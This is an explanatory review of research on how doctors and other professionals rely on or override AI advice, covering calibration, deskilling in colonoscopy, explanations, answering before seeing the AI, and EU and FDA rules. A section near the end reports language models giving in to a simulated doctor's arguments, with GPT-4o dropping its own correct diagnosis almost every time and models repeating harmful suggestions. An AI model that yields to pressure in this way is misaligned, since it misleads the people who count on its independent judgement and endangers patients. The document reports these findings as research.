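According to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, medical students deferred to wrong AI advice noticeably more than experienced primary care doctors did. One of the researchers suggests that experts can check an AI's explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

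However, professionals can use their knowledge to catch an AI's mistake only if they examine the case themselves. In a newer mammography study, reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the typical reader found 71% of cancers normally but 39% when the AI had missed them. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at those cases less often and for less time. They went wrong before they compared the AI's answer with their own, because they had gathered less evidence.

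Chest X-ray data collected by Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the AI's largest errors are not the easiest to catch. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu and colleagues grouped the AI's predictions by how far they were from the expert panel's probability. When the AI was off by less than 20 percentage points, seeing its prediction brought radiologists about 0.7 points closer to the panel. When it was off by more than 80, seeing its prediction moved them 17 points further away.

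Such large errors were rare, with 371 readings compared with about 176,000 in the most accurate group. But the harm grew steadily with the size of the error, and there is no sign that radiologists noticed absurd predictions and disregarded them. Nearly all the harm came from predictions that were too high, while predictions that were moderately too low helped.

### Who gains from AI?

If particular errors are this hard to spot, it might help professionals instead to know how their own skill compares with the AI's. Someone who knows they are worse than the AI can defer to it without having to understand each answer.

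Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, tested this with 732 online participants, who judged whether people in 160 photographs were over 21. For half the photographs, two thirds of the participants, chosen at random, also saw an AI's estimate of the probability that the person was over 21. The researchers told them that the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best. It was more accurate than about 94% of the people working alone.

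Each participant gave a probability for every photograph, which gave both an answer and a confidence level. For example, a 30% chance that someone is over 21 counts as answering "under 21" with 70% confidence. Caplin and colleagues measured calibration as the gap between a person's average confidence and the share of their answers that were right. Someone who is 75% confident on average and right 75% of the time is therefore perfectly calibrated, even if they are most confident about the photographs they get wrong. The measure shows how well people know their overall skill, but gives little information about whether they know which of their answers are doubtful.

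About four in five participants were overconfident, and average confidence was 10.6 points above average accuracy. Less accurate participants gained more from the AI, since they had more mistakes to correct. Among participants of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more. Participants who were inaccurate and knew it gained the most, nearly 10 percentage points.

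People who underestimated themselves did relatively badly on photographs where the AI was wrong, and those who overestimated themselves did relatively badly where it was right. Of everyone who saw the AI's predictions, 68% would have done better by copying them.

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* repeats the analysis with the 227 radiologists from Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. Martin, its author, counted yes-or-no answers on 15 findings, with the panel as the reference standard. The pattern is the same, but everything is smaller:

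| | Online participants judging ages | Radiologists reading X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 65.5% | 90.1% |
| Average gain from AI, in percentage points | 6.9 | 0.5 |
| Difference in gain if a person is one standard deviation more accurate | −2.2 | −0.7 |
| Difference in gain if a person is one standard deviation better calibrated | +1.4 | +0.5 |

If two radiologists are equally accurate and one is a standard deviation better calibrated, that radiologist gains about one more right answer in 200 from the AI than the other does. The link between calibration and gains stayed positive in all of Martin's variations, but in several it could have been due to chance. One of these compared confidence with accuracy separately within ten bands of confidence, which is a closer test of whether radiologists know which of their answers are doubtful. So there is modest evidence that knowing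 their overall skill helps professionals, and weaker evidence that knowing where they are likely to be wrong does.

Yu and colleagues had concluded from part of the same data that no simple trait predicts who gains from AI assistance. They tested years of experience, specialising in chest imaging, past use of AI tools and unaided accuracy. The difference is partly in the methods, since they studied 140 of the radiologists, scored probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and didn't look at calibration.

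Leaving out calibration probably matters most, because accurate radiologists also tend to be well calibrated. Accuracy reduces how much they gain from the AI and calibration increases it, so the two effects partly cancel in an analysis of accuracy alone. When Martin ran that analysis, the effect of accuracy was only half as large and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In a smaller sample of 140 radiologists, neither trait had a clear effect even when Martin analysed them together.

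The two papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A hospital could not use either paper to choose which radiologists should have the AI, because the differences Martin found are too small.

Yu and colleagues' result also casts doubt on some older claims that weaker doctors gain most from AI. A radiologist who happens to read a scan badly without AI will probably do better on the same scan the second time, with or without help. If researchers measure both skill and improvement on the same scans, bad luck looks like low skill followed by a large gain. When Yu and colleagues deliberately used the same scans for both, they found a strong link between low skill and large gains, but it vanished when they used separate scans.

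Experience can help radiologists resist errors planted in an AI's advice without predicting how much the AI improves their average performance. If most of the advice is good, resisting the occasional bad suggestion raises their average only slightly, and resisting good suggestions as well may cancel that gain.

### Do doctors learn from outcomes that contradict the AI?

People might get better at judging an AI if they could see how each case turned out. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians nearly ideal conditions for this. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as having high sensitivity to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

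The patients' labels made no difference to their chance of recovery, with or without the drug. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered whether or not they got the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Drug that works equally for everyone | Drug that does nothing |
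|---|---|---|
| "High" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness for "high" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness for "low" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the labels led to worse outcomes for the hypothetical patients. Physicians withheld an effective drug from 44% of the "low" group, which prevented about 22 recoveries per 100 patients, compared with 5 per 100 in the "high" group.

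Physicians' own results contained evidence against the labels. With the working drug, a typical physician would have seen about 19 of 27 treated "high" patients recover and about 12 of 17 treated "low" patients, roughly 70% in each group. With the useless drug, the typical physician would have seen about 24 of 34 treated patients and 18 of 26 untreated patients recover, again roughly 70% in each group.

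The physicians may have gone wrong by judging the drug on how often people recovered after taking it, without comparing them with people who hadn't taken it. Their ratings for "high" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, which is the percentage of treated patients who recovered. A physician who gives the drug to nearly everyone in a group also has few untreated patients for comparison. This is a milder version of the problem that loan companies and hospitals face when they see outcomes only for the people they chose to lend to or treat.

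The experiments don't show that the physicians deferred to the AI because it was an AI, and any authoritative label might have influenced them as much. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern among members of the public, using labels not explicitly attributed to an AI. In the new study, physicians who considered the AI reliable were no more influenced by its labels than those who didn't.

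The task was also artificial. Physicians had no medical history or test results to check the label against, and they weren't told whether the AI had been validated. Vinas and colleagues note that most doctors learn to follow tested classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, which is usually sensible. But feedback is far worse in real clinics, because outcomes arrive late, if at all, and differences between patients obscure the pattern.

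### Does the skill fade with use?

Doctors who rely on software may gradually lose the ability to work without it, and therefore to notice what it misses. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software at the end of 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Once the software was in place, the date determined whether it was on or off. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

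| | Colonoscopies | Share that found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The drop of six points is unlikely to be due to chance, although the true figure could be as small as 1.6 or as large as 10.5. It remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The researchers suggest that regular use of the software made doctors less motivated and less focused when they worked without it. If so, randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of such software, because doctors in the comparison group had already become worse. In the later period, the software seems to have added about three points to the detection rate, but the rate was still lower than the earlier rate without the software.

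That last row can also count against the researchers' explanation. Pooled trials suggest that such software raises detection by about eight points, so detection with it on should have been around 36% if nothing else had changed. It was about 11 points lower, a bigger shortfall than the six-point drop with the software off. The software may have worked less well here than in the trials, but something may also have lowered detection in every colonoscopy, with or without the software. Loss of skill could do this, but so could a change in patients or in the pace of work.

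Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled. Busier doctors may search less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each search took. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest at the start, which often happens after an unusually good run.

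Budzyń and colleagues argue that the passage of time can't explain the drop, because such experienced doctors' skills would hardly change in a few months. For the same reason, it's unlikely that they forgot how to find adenomas. A change in attention or habit is more plausible, and presumably easier to reverse. Doctors also found the more dangerous "advanced" adenomas at the same rate before and after, although there were too few of them for a firm conclusion.

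In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. If software reliably watches for growths, doctors may spend less effort on that and more on other tasks, such as exposing hidden folds of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. On this view, the change becomes unsafe only if hospitals let doctors lose the skills they need when the software fails. The distinction is fair, but the Polish study didn't measure whether doctors improved at anything else, so it provides no evidence of reallocation.

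In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on. They infer that doctors wait for the software's marks instead of searching systematically, and worry that trainees may never learn to search. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

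*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* describes a prospective trial that tracks how often doctors with different levels of experience find a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence so far inconsistent, because one observational study found a fall in unaided detection while a prospective trial found that doctors became neither better nor worse.

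## What helps people rely on AI in the right cases?

Hospitals and companies can prevent some bad overrides by taking choices away from people, for instance by letting an AI read some scans alone or forbidding small changes to a forecast. They can also leave the decision with people and try to improve it by changing how the advice looks, when it appears or what people know about it.

Such a remedy helps only if people respond to it differently when the advice is wrong than when it is right. A reminder that an AI makes mistakes will probably lead doctors to keep more of their right answers, but also more of their wrong ones. Which effect matters more depends on the AI. In the invented example above, with the stronger AI, only the AI was right in 18 cases out of 100, and only the person was right in 3. If a warning lowered uptake by 10 percentage points, the pair would lose 1.8 correct answers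 per 100 cases, and resistance would have to rise by 60 points to compensate. With the weaker AI, a 15-point rise would be enough. A warning that helps people use a mediocre AI can therefore do harm when the AI improves.

### Explanations

An explanation should help by showing what the AI based its answer on, so that a doctor can reject an answer based on a bad reason. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this by asking 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease explained a patient's breathing failure. Participants used a written history, test results and a chest X-ray. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from deliberately biased models. About half the participants, chosen at random, also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the prediction.

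Without AI, the participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far each kind of advice moved them from that level:

| | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased AI, and even that could be due to chance. Yet they showed clinicians that the AI was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

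Newer results on heat maps are mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons reading 25 brain scans were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The difference between the last two was too small to distinguish from chance. But *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites an experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 points more accurate with heat maps than with the AI's prediction alone.

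The results may differ because some explanations are easier to check than others. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A heat map over a lung lesion marks a spot the radiologist can inspect at once. Highlighted bones suggest that something is odd about the prediction, but the doctor still has to work out why the patient can't breathe.

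In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked alone. The other three groups saw either GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group that saw step-by-step reasoning was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI. The smaller gains in the groups that saw little or no explanation (5.0 points) and five possible diagnoses (2.5 points) could be due to chance.

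| Form of advice | GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | Radiologists gave the same diagnosis when it was right | Radiologists gave the same diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was right. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians notice and correct the model's errors. That fits the comparison with the list but not the one with the bare diagnosis, because radiologists in the step-by-step and bare-diagnosis groups repeated wrong diagnoses about equally often. The step-by-step group did better than the bare-diagnosis group mainly because GPT-4 was right in one more case out of 20 for that group, and its radiologists agreed with right answers more often.

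So this explanation seems to have raised uptake without lowering resistance, as a remedy should. But the evidence is thin, because GPT-4's step-by-step diagnosis was wrong in only four cases. The radiologists also gave no answer before seeing the advice, so the table measures agreement and not uptake or resistance directly.

Extra detail can also persuade people without informing them. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*) asked 240 online participants to judge used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some also saw what the AI had concluded from each source separately. When the two conclusions agreed, these participants followed the advice more often, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the conclusions agreed. When the conclusions conflicted, showing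 the conflict made no difference to what people did. The citations that Chanda and colleagues showed to physicians had a similar effect, both raising uptake and lowering resistance.

Giving doctors several options to make them think for themselves has not worked well either. In Sivaraman and colleagues' sepsis experiment, physicians who got one recommendation did better than those who got a list of treatments to avoid. When that list wrongly included good treatments, physicians tended to avoid them, choosing a listed treatment 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% for unaided physicians. Some physicians who saw two or three options complained that the options conflicted.

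### Accuracy figures and confidence signals

Telling people an AI's overall accuracy might also persuade them to defer to an AI that is better than they are, but in practice they seem to make little use of the figure. It also can't show them which answers are wrong. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, yet after seeing its answers they were right only 49.8% of the time. The more confident they had been in their own answer, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's conflicting one. Explanations then raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

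Showing the AI's confidence in each case is more promising in principle. A doctor who is right in 80% of similar cases has good reason to switch to an AI's diagnosis if the AI is 95% sure, but not if it is 60% sure. This works only if the percentages are well calibrated and the doctor pays attention to them. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, the displayed confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched to the AI's answer. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question raised appropriate switching by 12%.

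A confidence signal also can't expose errors that the AI makes with high confidence. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts reviewed predictions about blood cells with explanations of the AI's uncertainty. The explanations made them more confident in correct predictions with low uncertainty and less confident in wrong ones with high uncertainty. The paper reports no such improvement for wrong predictions with low uncertainty, which are the most likely to mislead. The study is only a first indication, since it had five participants and nine questions.

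In a June 2026 trial, Qazi's group, which had earlier planted errors in ChatGPT's advice to trained doctors, tested a nudge that gave physicians the model's usual accuracy and a confidence signal for each case. The usual accuracy should make physicians more or less willing to follow the model in general, while the case signal should help them see where to be careful. The trial had 72 physicians and six cases, three of them with planted errors. Because the advice in the other three was sound, the trial can show whether physicians who catch more errors also reject more good advice. It can't separate the effects of the two kinds of information, because the nudge combined them.

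### Writing down an answer first

If people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, they have to examine the case themselves, and they then have something to compare the advice with. Researchers call this and similar interruptions *cognitive forcing*.

The clearest test with professionals is *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), which asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's predictions with the image, while others had to record a provisional answer first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, which raised resistance when it was wrong but lowered uptake when it was right. They rarely revised an answer that the AI contradicted. They took no longer, but found the AI less useful. Since this AI was more accurate than the radiologists, lower uptake was a drawback, although the radiologists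 who saw the predictions at once gained little from them either.

In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians made diagnoses while thinking aloud. Those who saw the AI's advice after making an initial diagnosis were the most accurate, and they told right advice from wrong better than those who saw it together with the patient's information. The researchers attribute this to more thorough reading of the case and closer attention to the AI's reasons. Thinking aloud may also have helped, since it discourages people from just repeating their first answer, but few doctors do it on a ward.

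Elsewhere, forcing methods have often failed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent, in which three forcing methods did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations. In the experiments in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, some participants saw advice only if they asked for it. They followed the advice they requested more often than people who saw it automatically, whether it was right or wrong, presumably because they asked when they were unsure. When they didn't ask, they avoided more of the AI's errors but missed more of its right answers, so overall they were about as accurate as the people who saw advice automatically.

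People may also resist using these methods. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the methods that cut over-reliance most in earlier work were often the ones people found most frustrating.

### An AI that hears the doctor's opinion first

When the advice comes from a language model, the order of opinions affects the model as well as the doctor. Everett, Bunning and colleagues studied this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, the trial of 70 clinicians mentioned earlier, in which a specially instructed GPT-4 gave either the first or the second opinion. In both groups, the model could also produce a synthesis that listed where the two opinions agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis, so the trial can't show what the synthesis added.

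Overall, clinicians did about equally well in both orders. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. This doesn't show that the AI-first order is safe. The AI alone did at least as well as either group and its advice contained no planted errors, so clinicians who relied on it were usually getting good advice.

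The clinicians' answers also influenced the AI. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group. When the AI went second, its own list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it went first, even though the researchers had told it to disregard the clinician's answer.

An AI's agreement is weaker evidence that the person is right if the AI sometimes switches to the person's answer. In the first invented example, the person and the AI agreed in 75 cases and were right in 70 of them, or 93%. If the AI switches to the person's answer in half of the 25 disagreements, they agree in 87.5 cases on average and are right in 75 of them, or 86%. The AI also alerts the person to only half as many of their mistakes. The person may not notice, because people like to be agreed with. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) found in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted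 decision-making* that psychologists trusted an AI's recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when these matched their own judgement.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 versions of eight language models on 61 published hospital cases. Each model diagnosed a case alone, then again after seeing a simulated doctor's list of diagnoses and next steps. When the list came from an expert and included the right diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often on average. When the list omitted it, they included it 5.4 points less often. Some of the gain is copying, since the answer was on the expert's list. The loss ranged from almost nothing for Gemini 3 Pro to 29.8 points for GPT-4o.

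The team also had the doctor argue with the model. They measured how often a model that was wrong adopted the doctor's right diagnosis, and how often one that was right kept its answer when the doctor argued for a plausible wrong one. These are the model's own uptake and resistance:

| Model | Adopted the doctor's right diagnosis | Kept its own right diagnosis | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 3% | 1.03 |
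| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 86% | 54% | 1.41 |
| GPT-5, extended reasoning | 26% | 94% | 1.20 |

GPT-4o gave in to nearly every argument, so its agreement was almost no evidence that an argument was good. Extended reasoning made GPT-5 less likely to give in, but by this measure no better at telling good arguments from bad ones. The comparison is rough because the cases a model first gets wrong are probably harder than the ones it gets right. Newer models now exist, and the doctors were simulated.

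When the doctor's message opened with a sentence admitting low confidence in the reasoning, three newer models recovered the accuracy they had lost to misleading lists and still benefited from expert ones. They also repeated fewer of the doctor's harmful suggestions, although GPT-5 still repeated many of the most dangerous ones. But a doctor who is confidently wrong won't add such a sentence. Letting the model analyse the case before it receives the doctor's opinion is safer, and Lopez and colleagues recommend this for models that are easily swayed. If the doctor also writes down an answer before seeing the model's, there are two independent opinions to compare.

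### Training and feedback

Training could teach doctors where an AI goes wrong and how to check it. Qazi's first trial can't show whether this works, because all the doctors in it had taken the training. The coaching at Penda's Kenyan clinics seems to have changed behaviour, but it mainly encouraged clinicians to act on warnings that were mostly right, so it provides little evidence on whether coaching helps them resist wrong ones.

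General attitudes to AI are a poor target for training. The review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found that clinicians' prior attitude to AI had one of the most consistent effects on how they used it, while the effects of expertise and explanations varied more. A course that makes doctors generally more trusting of AI will mostly lead them to accept more of its advice, both correct and incorrect, and one that makes them more suspicious will mostly lead them to reject more of both.

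Feedback on past overrides is more specific, since it can show people which of their disagreements were justified. But estimating how often a person's overrides help, to within 10 percentage points, takes about 100 overrides. A sales planner with a few hundred products can make that many in a month or two. In the hospital records that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, the median radiologist would see about seven flagged clots a year and, at the average rejection rate, reject about one of them. That is too few to assess the radiologist's judgement, so a hospital would have to pool cases and look for patterns, such as a kind of scan on which its radiologists wrongly reject the software's findings.

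The feedback also has to include the right comparison, which the physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments seem to have neglected. A sales planner needs to see the error of the software's forecast beside the error of the edited one. If a physician rejected an AI's diagnosis, somebody would have to follow up with the patient to learn whether it was right.

### Rules that depend on a human check

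Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The article will cover many AI medical devices but not ordinary sales forecasting. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to delay it until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, and until December 2027 for other high-risk systems.

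A 2016 US statute exempts some clinical decision support software from the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) rules for medical devices if, among other conditions, a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations and doesn't rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. The FDA's 2022 guidance also ruled out the exemption for software that gave one specific answer instead of a list of options. In January 2026, the agency revised the guidance and said it would not enforce the device rules for such software when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

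The trials described here offer little support for the old preference for showing people a list of options instead of a single answer. When GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw it in a list of five repeated it far more often than those who saw only one answer. Physicians treating sepsis made no better use of several options than of one.

The evidence also gives little reason to assume that doctors will catch an AI's errors if they can review the basis for its recommendations. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had an unusually good chance to do so, because they had already recorded a first answer and could see the cited passages. Yet their final answers were right in only 31 of the 92 cases where the AI was wrong.

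These were exam-style questions, where the physicians knew nothing that the AI didn't. The emergency doctors in Alur and colleagues' study did better because they knew things about their patients that the score left out. A doctor who checks only the software's reasons will miss that kind of evidence, which comes from examining the patient. Explanations and override buttons can't replace that examination.
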